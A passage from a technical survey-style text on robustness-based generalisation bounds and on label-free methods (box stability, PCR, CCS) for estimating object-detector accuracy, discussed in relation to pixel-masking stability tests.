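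These cells are also unsuited to a masking test. Blackening a bright pixel moves its colour values from the bright half to the dark half, which puts the masked photo in a different cell from the original, so the theorem doesn't limit the difference between their losses. Larger cells could contain both photos, but $\varepsilon$ would still be the largest difference within a cell, whereas a stability rate is an average over random masks. A mask that changes the loss within a cell gives a lower limit on $\varepsilon$, but even a thousand masks that leave the loss unchanged don't give an upper limit.

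Xu and Mannor also prove that a training procedure generalises as the training set grows if and only if it is "weakly robust", which requires the average loss on nearly all large test sets to be close to, or below, the training loss. This condition is almost a restatement of generalisation. It doesn't compare a photo with slightly altered versions of it, so a model can generalise without being stable under masking. The classifier built from PixelDefend's parts, for example, can meet the condition and still fail on most slightly noisy photos.

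Stability to changed inputs and stability to changed training data are separate properties. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2022) states that lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero, can be robust in Xu and Mannor's sense without being algorithmically stable.

### Counting only the cells that contain photos

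Most of the possible cells contain nothing like a photograph. A random choice of dark and bright values looks like static, and cameras practically never produce it. Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore replace most of the dependence on $K$ with the number of cells that contain at least one training photo. If this number is $T$ and the loss is at most 1, the second term of the bound becomes

$$(\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}.$$

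The total number of cells now appears only inside a logarithm. The main step in the proof deals with the empty cells. Estimating each one's probability separately would bring back the square root of $K$, so the proof instead shows that the occupied cells have a total probability close to 1, which leaves little for the empty cells combined.

This is a large improvement when there are many cells and few contain photos. If all of COCO's training photos fell into 100 cells, the new term would stay below 1 even after splitting 175 colour values, while the original term stays below 1 for at most 16. But splitting all 1,228,800 values makes $\ln K$ about 852,000, and the new term is then about 21, or 2,100 percentage points, even if every training photo falls into the same cell.

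Kawaguchi and colleagues also reduced the number of cells by projecding each image onto three random directions. This gave 100 cells for real image collections with about 60,000 training images, and fewer than 30 of those cells contained images. They conclude that their bound is much tighter than the original in such cases. For a loss between 0 and 1, however, their simpler formula gives a term of 16 points with 30 occupied cells, while the original gives 5 points with all 100. The new formula has larger constants, so it gives a smaller term than the original only when the difference between $K$ and $T$ is far bigger. Coarse cells also make a small $\varepsilon$ less likely, since images with the same three projected values may have little else in common.

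Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, show that $\varepsilon$ can make the bound useless even when the number of cells is manageable. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, $\varepsilon$ equals 1 whenever a cell contains both a correctly classified training photo and a possible photo that the model gets wrong, so the bound is at least 100%. This happens even to the best possible classifier if the classes overlap, as when a blurred photo could show either a dog or a wolf.

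They fix this by averaging over the cells instead of taking the worst one. One version uses the largest difference in loss within each cell, weighted by the share of training photos there. Another uses the average difference in loss between a training photo and a new photo from the same cell. A third drops the training loss and uses the average loss on new photos in each cell. They computed the bounds for 20 networks trained on ImageNet, with 10,000 cells built around randomly chosen images. The table gives four of the results, which hold with 99% confidence.

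| Network | Test error | Worst difference in any cell | Average difference | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 152.7% | 91.7% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50, first version | 23.9% | 143.1% | 74.3% | 54.6% |
| ResNet-152, second version | 17.7% | 133.7% | 55.2% | 46.8% |
| Swin Transformer B, second version | 15.9% | 134.5% | 55.1% | 44.4% |

Averaging the largest differences barely improved on using the worst cell, and gave a bound of 134.2% for the Swin Transformer. Only the two versions that average within each cell gave bounds below 100%, and they did so for all 20 networks.

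These bounds achieve less than they seem to. Than and colleagues can't compute the averages exactly, so they estimate them from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the Swin Transformer's errors on 50,000 labelled images gives an upper limit of 16.6% on its error rate, compared with 44.4% from their bound.

The version of the theorem based on average differences is the closest to a masking test, because both average over random changes. But the theorem compares a training photo with other natural photos in its cell, such as another picture of a similar dog, while a masking test compares a photo with copies of itself that have black dots.

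### Margins and Lipschitz constants

Two kinds of stability give $\varepsilon$ directly. Suppose a classifier with two labels keeps its label within a distance $\gamma$ of every training photo, where $\gamma$ now stands for a margin. If no cell is wider than the margin and all photos in a cell have the same correct label, the loss is the same for a training photo and any other photo in its cell, so $\varepsilon=0$. For a loss with Lipschitz constant $L$, cells of width $\gamma$ give $\varepsilon=L\gamma$. Xu and Mannor's theorem applies directly in both cases. A larger margin or a smaller Lipschitz constant allows fewer, larger cells.

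The number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of ways photos can vary. Suppose photos varied in only five ways, and a classifier kept its label across a third of the range of each. With two labels, and three intervals for each kind of variation, there would be $2\times3^5=486$ cells. With 118,000 training photos, the bound on the gap would be 7.6 points. With ten kinds of variation, there would be 118,098 cells, and the bound would exceed 100 points.

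This also explains how the network in Petersen and Zech's proof can be stable around every training photo and still fail on half of all new ones. Covering the possible photos with cells as small as the network's margin can take far more cells than there are training photos. Most new photos then fall in cells that contain no training photo. Stability generalises only if the stable regions around the training photos also contain most new photos.

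For neural networks, Xu and Mannor bound $L$ using the size of the weights. In the earlier example of 20 layers that can each double a difference, $L$ is about a million, so keeping $\varepsilon$ below 0.1 requires cells narrower than one ten-millionth of the brightness range. The calculation doesn't include the number of units in each layer, so a wider network isn't automatically worse. A bound by Hou and colleagues uses a separate Lipschitz constant for each cell, and these constants can be much smaller than $L$. However, Than and colleagues note that this bound still contains the term $\sqrt{K/n}$.

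A masking test can rule out a large margin or a small Lipschitz constant, but it can't establish either. If a mask changes a photo by a distance of 14,189 and lowers a box's score from 0.80 to 0.30, the score's Lipschitz constant must be at least $0.5/14{,}189$, or about 0.000035. Another change of the same size might lower the score much further. The theorems also concern the loss around the training photos, while a masking test normally uses new photos.

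### Why smooth fitting may need a large network

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connect the Lipschitz constant to the size of the network. Suppose there are $n$ training examples, each made up of $d$ numbers, and the labels contain some random noise. A model with $p$ parameters that fits even part of the noise must have a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

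$$L\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

leaving out logarithms and a factor that depends on how much of the noise it fits. The formula assumes that the inputs have a typical length of 1 and are spread out in a way that resembles points on a high-dimensional sphere. It also assumes that the parameters aren't enormous.

About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ labels, but fitting them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with $n$ or $d$, takes about $nd$. For COCO's training photos at 640 × 640 pixels, those counts are 118,000 and 145 billion. The largest YOLO26 has 55.7 million parameters, so the formula gives it a minimum Lipschitz constant of about 50.

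That figure is only a rough illustration. Neighbouring pixels are so alike that the effective value of $d$ is much lower than 1,228,800. The law also doesn't apply to a detector that doesn't fit the noise in its labels, such as one that draws a sensible box where a person drew a careless one.

The result reverses the usual view of network size. In the classical bounds, each additional parameter weakens the guarantee, but under this law a network with too few parameters must change sharply between nearby inputs to fit noise. The law shows only that size is necessary for fitting noise smoothly, not that a large network will be smooth or that a smooth one will do well on new photos.

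A masking test can compare small and large detectors from the same family. If the larger ones were more stable under masking, this would fit the law, but their greater accuracy could also explain it. The test can't check whether a network is as smooth as the law allows, since that would require an upper limit on $L$.

### Counting errors under the worst perturbation

Robust PAC learning uses a stricter definition of error. Let $U(x)$ be the set of allowed changed copies of photo $x$, including $x$ itself. The robust error of a classifier $h$ is

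$$R_U(h)=\Pr\big[h(x')\ne y\ \text{for some}\ x'\in U(x)\big],$$

where $y$ is the correct label of $x$. A photo counts as an error if even one allowed change leads to a wrong label.

For a fixed classifier, this hardly changes the statistics. Each photo still contributes either 0 or 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin as for ordinary error. If the classifier is chosen from $N$ candidates, the margin is also the same as for ordinary error, and it depends on $\ln N$ but not on the number of allowed changes. It is hard to tell whether a photo counts as an error, because there are about $10^{403}$ ways to blacken exactly 100 pixels of a 640 × 640 photo, too many to check.

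In ordinary PAC learning, if a set of classifiers has finite VC dimension, the one with the fewest training errors will do well given enough data. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove that when such a set is infinite, the classifier with the fewest robust training errors may not achieve low robust error, even with unlimited data. Learning is still possible, but the learner may have to combine several classifiers, for example by majority vote, into one that isn't in the original set.

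Hopkins and colleagues extend their link between realisable and agnostic learning to robust learning. In its basic form, their method runs a learner for the realisable version on a set of unlabelled photos, once for every labelling that some candidate could produce. It then keeps the result with the fewest errors on a separate labelled set. With 50 photos and two possible labels, this could take up to $2^{50}$ runs, or about a million billion. The agnostic version is more realistic here. If the allowed changes can cover a small object completely, perhaps no detector can find it in every changed copy, so the zero robust error that the realisable version assumes may be impossible.

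A masking test on labelled photos gives only a lower bound on the robust error. Suppose a tester allows any change of up to 100 pixels, tries 1,000 random masks of that size on each photo and finds at least one error on 8% of the photos. The robust error on the whole set of photos is then at least 8%. It could be far higher, because a deliberately chosen mask may cause an error on a photo where none of the 1,000 random masks did.

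## Whether measured stability predicts accuracy on new images

Stability could help predict accuracy even where no theorem links the two. If steadier predictions usually go with fewer errors, a tester could use stability to estimate a detector's accuracy on unlabelled phone photos. This link could take two forms, and each needs its own evidence. It could hold across models, so that the steadier of two detectors is usually the more accurate on the same photos, or across sets of photos, so that a detector is usually more accurate on the sets where its boxes are steadier.

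### Sensitivity and test error in classifiers

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared thousands of classifiers. Their main measure was the Jacobian $J(x)$, a table of how fast each class probability changes with each value in the image. If every value in the image receives a little Gaussian noise with variance $\epsilon$, the expected squared change in the probabilities is about

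$$\epsilon\,\|J(x)\|_F^2,$$

where $\|J(x)\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is average-case sensitivity to very small changes, and calculating it requires no labels.

They trained 2,160 fully connected networks of many sizes and designs on CIFAR-10. All classified every training image correctly, so a network's test error was also its generalisation gap. Networks with lower average sensitivity tended to have a smaller gap, and the same was true of 2,097 networks trained on CIFAR-100. The evidence is a set of scatter plots without a correlation coefficient. A second measure of sensitivity counted how often a network's internal units switched on or off as an image slid sideways. This count did not generally correlate with the gap, because it depended heavily on the network's size.

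The link was weaker for single images. The images with the highest sensitivity were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images were many orders of magnitude less sensitive than correctly classified ones. The two-class case helps explain why. If the network gives one class a probability $P$, the slope of that probability is $P(1-P)$ times the slope of the underlying score. This factor is 0.25 at $P=0.5$ and 0.001 at $P=0.999$, so a very confident network looks stable whether it is right or wrong. Novak and colleagues also tested the slopes of the scores, which lack this factor, and found that they predicted test performance less well. The original measure may therefore work partly because it detects low confidence.

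Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, measured how accuracy falls as a change grows. They blended each training image with another one, in proportions from 0% to 50%, and plotted accuracy on the blends against the proportion. Their Gi-score, modelled on the Gini coefficient of income inequality, measures how far this curve falls short of a network that no blending can fool. If $\alpha$ is the size of the change, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $A(\alpha)$ is the accuracy, the definition simplifies to

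$$\text{Gi} = 2\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,\big(1-A(\alpha)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The factor $1-\alpha$ gives the most weight to errors caused by small changes. If two networks both end at 60% accuracy under the strongest blending, one that declines to that level in a straight line scores 0.13, while one that drops to it as soon as blending begins scores 0.40. They would look equal if tested only at full strength. A tester could summarise a masking test in the same way, with the stability rate in place of $A$ and the masking rate in place of $\alpha$.

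Schiff and colleagues applied the Gi-score to 550 networks from a 2020 competition, spanning eight combinations of network type and image collection. The competition graded each method by how much information it added about the generalisation gap beyond the network's settings, with zero meaning none. The best version of the Gi-score, which blended images of the same class, averaged 21.41, compared with 21.43 for the winning entry, which combined two measures. But the Gi-score's grade was 42.44 for networks trained on photos of flowers and only 0.84 for one group trained on CIFAR-10, so it would have been nearly useless for choosing among the networks in that group.

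Blending predicted the gap better than the other changes they tried, including Gaussian noise. In a separate experiment, they rotated, shifted or recoloured the test images too, and computed the Gi-score from the same kind of change. The Gi-score was then the best of three predictors in 14 of 16 comparisons. So stability under a given change is a reasonable guide to accuracy on images with that change. But both experiments used labelled training images, which an app's user doesn't have.

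### Better classifiers can be more sensitive to noise

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, found a much stronger correlation between stability and accuracy, but one that is awkward for masking tests. They compared random diffeomorphisms, smooth deformations that bend the image slightly and move its points by about one pixel, with random noise of the same Euclidean length. Their measure, $R$, is the typical squared change in the network's output under deformation divided by that under noise.

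An untrained network has an $R$ of about 1. After training, good networks had values between about 0.01 and 0.1, while simple fully connected ones stayed at 1 or above. Across 15 network designs trained on CIFAR-10, the logarithms of $R$ and of the test error had a correlation of 0.97, and the error was roughly

$$0.2\sqrt R.$$

An $R$ of 0.04 therefore goes with an error of about 4%, and an $R$ of 0.01 with about 2%.

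Neither half of the ratio predicted the error nearly as well alone. The more accurate networks were actually more sensitive to noise, and training on more images increased that sensitivity. Petrini and colleagues suggest that this is because an accurate network has to change its output steeply near the boundary between two classes. In *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022), Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues found the same pattern when the training images themselves contained noise. They trace it to pooling, which merges neighbouring values inside the network. An earlier step has already removed the negative values, so the noise accumulates instead of cancelling out.

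Random masking changes pixels independently, so it resembles noise more than smooth deformation. If detectors behave like these classifiers, the detector whose boxes are steadier under masking could be less accurate. Novak and colleagues compared only fully connected networks and measured the change in class probabilities, so the finding doesn't directly contradict theirs. But it means that no general rule links stability under noise to accuracy across different designs.

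### The box stability score

Yang and colleagues studied the link between stability and accuracy across sets of photos, for one detector at a time. Their method perturbs the detector instead of the photo. It runs the detector on each photo once normally and once with dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers inside the backbone to zero. It then matches the two lists of boxes one-to-one, as in a masking test, and averages the overlap of the matched boxes over all the photos to get the box stability score.

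The average covers only matched pairs, and the number of pairs equals the number of boxes in the shorter list. If dropout removes three of a photo's four boxes and leaves the fourth where it was, the photo gets a perfect score, although the three missing boxes would count as lost in a masking test.

To test whether the score tracks accuracy, Yang and colleagues took ten labelled collections of photos with vehicles and made 50 sets of 250 photos from each, altering the brightness, colour, sharpness or angle. Their main detector was RetinaNet, a single-stage design, with a ResNet-50 backbone trained on COCO. Across the altered sets, a straight line relating its box stability score to its mAP accounted for more than 94% of the variation in mAP ($R^2 > 0.94$). This figure is probably a little optimistic, because they had chosen where to apply dropout and how strongly so as to make $R^2$ as high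 as possible.

In a second, more demanding test, they fitted the line to altered sets from nine collections, then used it to estimate the detector's mAP on the tenth without looking at its labels. The table gives the average error in points of mAP for this detector and for a version trained to find pedestrians. The last row, calculated from the mAPs they report, gives the error from ignoring the photos and guessing the mean mAP of the other collections.

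| Basis of the estimate | Vehicles, 10 collections | Pedestrians, 9 collections |
|---|---|---|
| Box stability score | 2.25 | 3.29 |
| Share of boxes above a confidence threshold | 4.46 | 4.13 |
| Entropy (uncertainty) of the class scores | 5.52 | 3.42 |
| Average confidence | 7.60 | 4.13 |
| Mean of the other collections | 4.99 | 5.84 |

For vehicles, the box stability score had less than half the error of the simple guess, while two of the three confidence-based methods did worse than the guess. For pedestrians, it was only slightly more accurate than entropy. An average error of 2.25 points is small enough to distinguish a collection on which the detector scores 40 from one on which it scores 30, but not 32 from 30. The error was 4.8 points on one vehicle collection and 6.4 on one pedestrian collection.

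The method worked less well with other detectors. With Faster R-CNN and a transformer backbone, $R^2$ was 0.83, and Yang and colleagues call the correlation "somehow weak" for the other two combinations they tried. The average error for these three ranged from 3.8 to 4.8 points. For RetinaNet with a transformer backbone, the share of boxes above a confidence threshold gave a better estimate. Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers may react less to dropout.

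The score is also unreliable for very hard photos and for single photos. When mAP is below about 15, the detector misses so many objects that few boxes are left to compare. For individual boxes with a stability above 0.5, $R^2$ between a box's stability and its IoU with the labelled object was 0.72, compared with 0.49 for confidence, but Yang and colleagues consider even 0.72 weak. They recommend the score only for groups of photos, and found that the average error was about 2.5 points once a group had more than 50.

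None of these figures applies to masking, because black pixels and internal dropout disturb a detector in different ways. Estimating mAP from a masking test would require repeating the experiment with masks, which means measuring the stability rate and the mAP on many labelled collections, fitting a line and checking it on collections left out of the fit. The line would apply only to that detector, masking rate and fill value.

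### When agreement is a bad sign

Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, criticize the box stability score because random dropout makes its value vary between runs, it requires running the detector a second time, and it ignores confidence. The variation matters little in practice, since Yang and colleagues' average error varied by only about 0.1 points between runs. The second run does take extra time, but this is a minor problem when results aren't needed quickly. Ignoring confidence is more serious, because a detector can predict the same wrong box every time.

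An alternative, Prediction Consistency and Reliability (PCR), uses the candidate boxes that exist before non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes the duplicates, without perturbing the photo or the detector. For each final box, PCR draws the smallest rectangle that encloses all the overlapping candidates. It then averages the rectangle's IoU with the final box and the closeness of their centres, where 1 means identical. Suppose the final box is 100 pixels square and its candidates extend 10 pixels further on the left and right. The rectangle measures 120 × 100 pixels, so the IoU is 0.83. The centres coincide, which scores 1, so the box gets a consistency of 0.92.

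PCR counts this consistency almost only for boxes with a confidence below 0.5. The candidates that NMS deletes around such a box are even less confident. Yoo and colleagues argue that the detector is repeatedly predicting boxes where there is no real object, and in their data, higher consistency among low-confidence boxes went with lower mAP. PCR's second score is the share of the candidates' total weight that belongs to boxes with a confidence above 0.5, with more confident candidates weighing more. Higher values of this score went with higher mAP.

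Part of the first correlation may arise because a high consistency score can simply mean that the detector is unsure about most of its boxes. The score is an average over all final boxes, but boxes with confidence above 0.5 count as nearly zero. If ten boxes each have a consistency of 0.9, the photo's score is 0.72 when eight of them have low confidence and 0.18 when two do. But when Yoo and colleagues gave all boxes equal weight, the score still predicted mAP better than the older methods did, so the agreement itself seems to help predict mAP.

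They compared PCR with the box stability score using Yang and colleagues' method, which fits a line to altered photos and uses it to estimate mAP on the unaltered photos of a collection left out of the fit. They ran it with the original alterations and with ten corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities. The table gives the average error for vehicles, in points of mAP.

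| Detector and backbone | Box stability, original alterations | PCR, original alterations | Box stability, corruptions | PCR, corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 13.50 | 6.57 |
| RetinaNet, Swin-T | 7.69 | 3.82 | 5.18 | 4.26 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 3.33 | 3.98 | 10.32 | 7.23 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 5.57 | 3.36 | 6.85 | 4.70 |

PCR did better in seven of the eight comparisons for vehicles and in all eight for pedestrians. Combining the two methods reduced the average error on the corruptions from 5.69 to 5.15 points, so each seems to capture information that the other doesn't.

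The jump from 3.11 to 13.50 is the most important result for anyone planning a masking test. In both cases the line predicted mAP on ordinary photos, and only the photos used to fit it differed. So a line fitted to corrupted photos can be badly wrong about ordinary ones. If the collections had similar mAPs to those in Yang and colleagues' study, both methods did worse here than guessing the mean of the other collections. A relationship between stability and accuracy found in corrupted photos therefore needs checking on ordinary ones.

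PCR also depends on the detector producing many candidates around each object. RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN do this, but detectors that work without NMS, such as DETR and YOLO26's default branch, mostly don't. Yoo and colleagues did not test any of these NMS-free detectors, and the scores might mean something quite different for them.

### Comparing altered copies of a photo

The Cumulative Consensus Score (CCS), from Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), is the detector method closest to a masking test, because it perturbs the photo. It makes nine mildly altered copies of each photo by changing the brightness, contrast, colour or sharpness, or by adding slight blur or noise. None of these changes moves an object. For every pair of copies, the method matches the detector's boxes one-to-one, sets any IoU of 0.5 or less to zero, and averages the IoUs over the matched boxes. The photo's score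 is the average over all pairs.

In one illustration, a detector finds two objects in the first and second copies but only one in the third. The first and second copies have two matched pairs, with IoUs of 0.56 and 0.60, which average 0.58. The second and third copies have one matched pair, with an IoU of 0.59. The best IoU between the first and third copies is 0.47, which counts as zero. The photo's score is the average of 0.58, 0.59 and 0, which is 0.39. As with the box stability score, the box missing from the third copy does not lower the result for the second and third copies.

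Manoharan and colleagues used CCS to choose between two detectors on each of 1,000 KITTI photos, then checked the choice against the labels. They measured each detector's accuracy on a photo by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They left out photos where the two detectors had nearly equal F1 scores or where their CCS differed by less than a threshold.

| Detectors compared | mAP of each | Photos kept | CCS and F1 prefer the same detector |
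|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet | 43.1 and 49.8 | 130 | 95.4% |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD300 | 33.1 and 50.5 | 148 | 91.2% |
| RetinaNet with less and more training | 48.4 and 51.9 | 128 | 89.1% |
| Faster R-CNN with 1 and 50 training passes | 44.7 and 51.0 | 217 | 73.3% |

They conclude that CCS agrees with F1 and two other accuracy measures more than 90% of the time, but only three of their twelve comparisons reach that level. Agreement with one measure, which also accounts for class confidence, was between 62% and 81%. The last row of the table is also concerning, because a tester would want to catch a barely trained detector.

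The selection of photos is a bigger problem. Without labels, nobody can tell which photos have nearly equal F1 scores and should be left out. For the first pair of detectors, the published percentages imply that about 640 of the 1,000 photos were near-ties, and a quarter of these passed the CCS threshold. Someone using CCS would therefore have picked a detector on about 290 photos. The pick would have been right on 124 of them (about 43%) and wrong on 6, and on the other 160 or so neither detector was clearly better.

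CCS still did far better than three simpler signals, which were all close to chance. For the same pair, the detector with the higher average confidence was the better one on 55% of the photos kept for that comparison. Average IoU between copies, without one-to-one matching, identified the better detector on 56%, and the stability of the number of boxes did so on 46%.

### Agreement and accuracy in one formula

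Manoharan and colleagues support their method with a short lemma. Suppose a photo contains one object. In each altered copy, independently, the detector draws the correct box with probability $q$ and otherwise draws nothing. Two copies agree if both have the box or neither does. The first happens with probability $q^2$ and the second with probability $(1-q)^2$, so

$$\Pr[\text{two copies agree}] = q^2+(1-q)^2.$$

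A detector that is right 90% of the time agrees with itself with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. One that is right 10% of the time does so with probability 0.01 + 0.81, which is also 0.82. Agreement is lowest, at 0.5, for a detector that is right half the time, and it rises in both directions from there. Solving for $q$ shows that an agreement of $a$ always fits two accuracies,

$$q=\frac{1\pm\sqrt{2a-1}}{2},$$

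unless $a$ is exactly 0.5. So agreement increases with accuracy only above one half, and a tester needs some other evidence that the detector is in that range.

For two detectors with accuracies $q_1$ and $q_2$, the difference in agreement is

$$2(q_1-q_2)(q_1+q_2-1).$$

By the lemma, if both accuracies are above one half, the more accurate detector has the higher expected agreement. By the formula, this also holds whenever the two accuracies add up to more than 1. For example, a detector that is right 90% of the time has an expected agreement of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for one that is right 30% of the time. But a detector that is right 70% of the time has an expected agreement of only 0.58, compared with 0.68 for one that is right 20% of the time.

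The trouble comes from counting two misses as agreement. Manoharan and colleagues' software scores a pair of copies as zero if neither has a box, which makes the expected score $q^2$. Thakur and Singhal left joint misses out when comparing pairs of prompts. Doing the same here would make the expected score $q^2/(1-(1-q)^2)$, or $q/(2-q)$.

| Accuracy $q$ | Joint misses count as agreement | Joint misses score zero | Joint misses left out |
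|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Either change makes the score rise with accuracy over the whole range. But if joint misses score zero, a detector that correctly returns an empty list for every copy of a photo with no objects gets the lowest possible score. Neither change helps if the detector draws the same false box in every copy, since that counts as perfect agreement.

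The assumption of independence is even less realistic. All the copies come from one photo, and a bicycle half hidden behind a bush is hard to find in every one of them. If $q$ varies from photo to photo with mean $\bar q$ and variance $v$, the average agreement becomes

$$\bar q^2+(1-\bar q)^2+2v.$$

Suppose a detector is right 70% of the time overall. If $q$ is 0.7 for every photo, the agreement is 0.58. If the detector always succeeds on 70% of the photos and always fails on the rest, the variance of $q$ is 0.21 and the agreement is 1. A detector with 70% accuracy can therefore have any agreement between 0.58 and 1, depending on how its errors are spread across photos. If joint misses are scored as zero, the range is 0.49 to 0.70. Masking only a few pixels leaves each copy almost complete, so a detector's errors under masking may well be closer to the second case, where agreement is a poor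 guide to accuracy.

### What each method perturbs

The methods differ in what they disturb and in what they compare, which limits the conclusions that a tester can take from each.

| Method | What it perturbs | What the correlation helps to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm (Novak and colleagues) | the image, very slightly | which of many similar networks has the smaller generalisation gap |
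| Gi-score (Schiff and colleagues) | labelled training images | the same, for some kinds of network |
| Relative stability (Petrini and colleagues) | the image, by deformation and by noise | which network design has the lower test error |
| Box stability score (Yang and colleagues) | numbers inside the detector | on which set of photos one detector has the higher mAP |
| PCR (Yoo and colleagues) | nothing | the same |
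| CCS (Manoharan and colleagues) | the image, by mild changes in colour, sharpness and noise | which of two detectors does better on a photo, if the scores differ clearly |

None of these studies masks random pixels. The box stability results make it plausible that a detector is less accurate on a set of images where masking changes more of its boxes, but they don't show by how much. The evidence is mixed on whether stability can identify the better of two detectors. CCS usually ranked the better one higher, but the classifiers in Petrini and colleagues' study became more sensitive to noise as they became more accurate.

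### Work from 2026

The lemma shows that a model's agreement with itself can't reveal an error it makes every time, and recent research mostly tries to overcome this weakness. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that estimates based only on a model's own outputs get worse under distribution shift, because the shift amplifies the model's biases. It therefore adds a second, general-purpose model and combines the predictions of both into a stand-in for the missing labels, giving more weight to the more confident one. It then measures how closely the original model matches the result. The paper reports consistent improvements over earlier methods across various datasets and network designs. A tester could similarly run a second detector on the unmasked photos. If it finds a bicycle that the first detector misses under every mask, the first detector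 may be wrong about that photo despite its perfect stability. This comparison would not reveal an object that both detectors miss.

*RSOD* (2026) uses agreement between copies of an image to decide which boxes to trust when training a detector for sonar images, where labels are scarce. One network draws boxes on an unlabelled image and on mirrored and rescaled copies of it, and each box gets a reliability score based on whether its position and class stay the same. The boxes then serve as substitute labels for training. By the reasoning above, a false box that appears in every copy would also score high, and training on it could reinforce the mistake.

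*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates a radar detector's error rate without using stability. Its more robust method compares the detector's outputs with the mix of classes in the training data, and most of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. The method would probably work less well on phone photos, because one person's album may contain a much larger share of dogs than COCO does.

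Most methods for estimating accuracy without labels also assume that the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same, even if the kinds of input change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) sets out to relax this assumption for cases where the population changes and the quality of the data deteriorates at the same time. For example, someone could be using a phone with a scratched lens in an unfamiliar city. A detector's stability rate might fall for either reason, so a tester who sees it fall should check the camera before concluding that the new scenes are harder.
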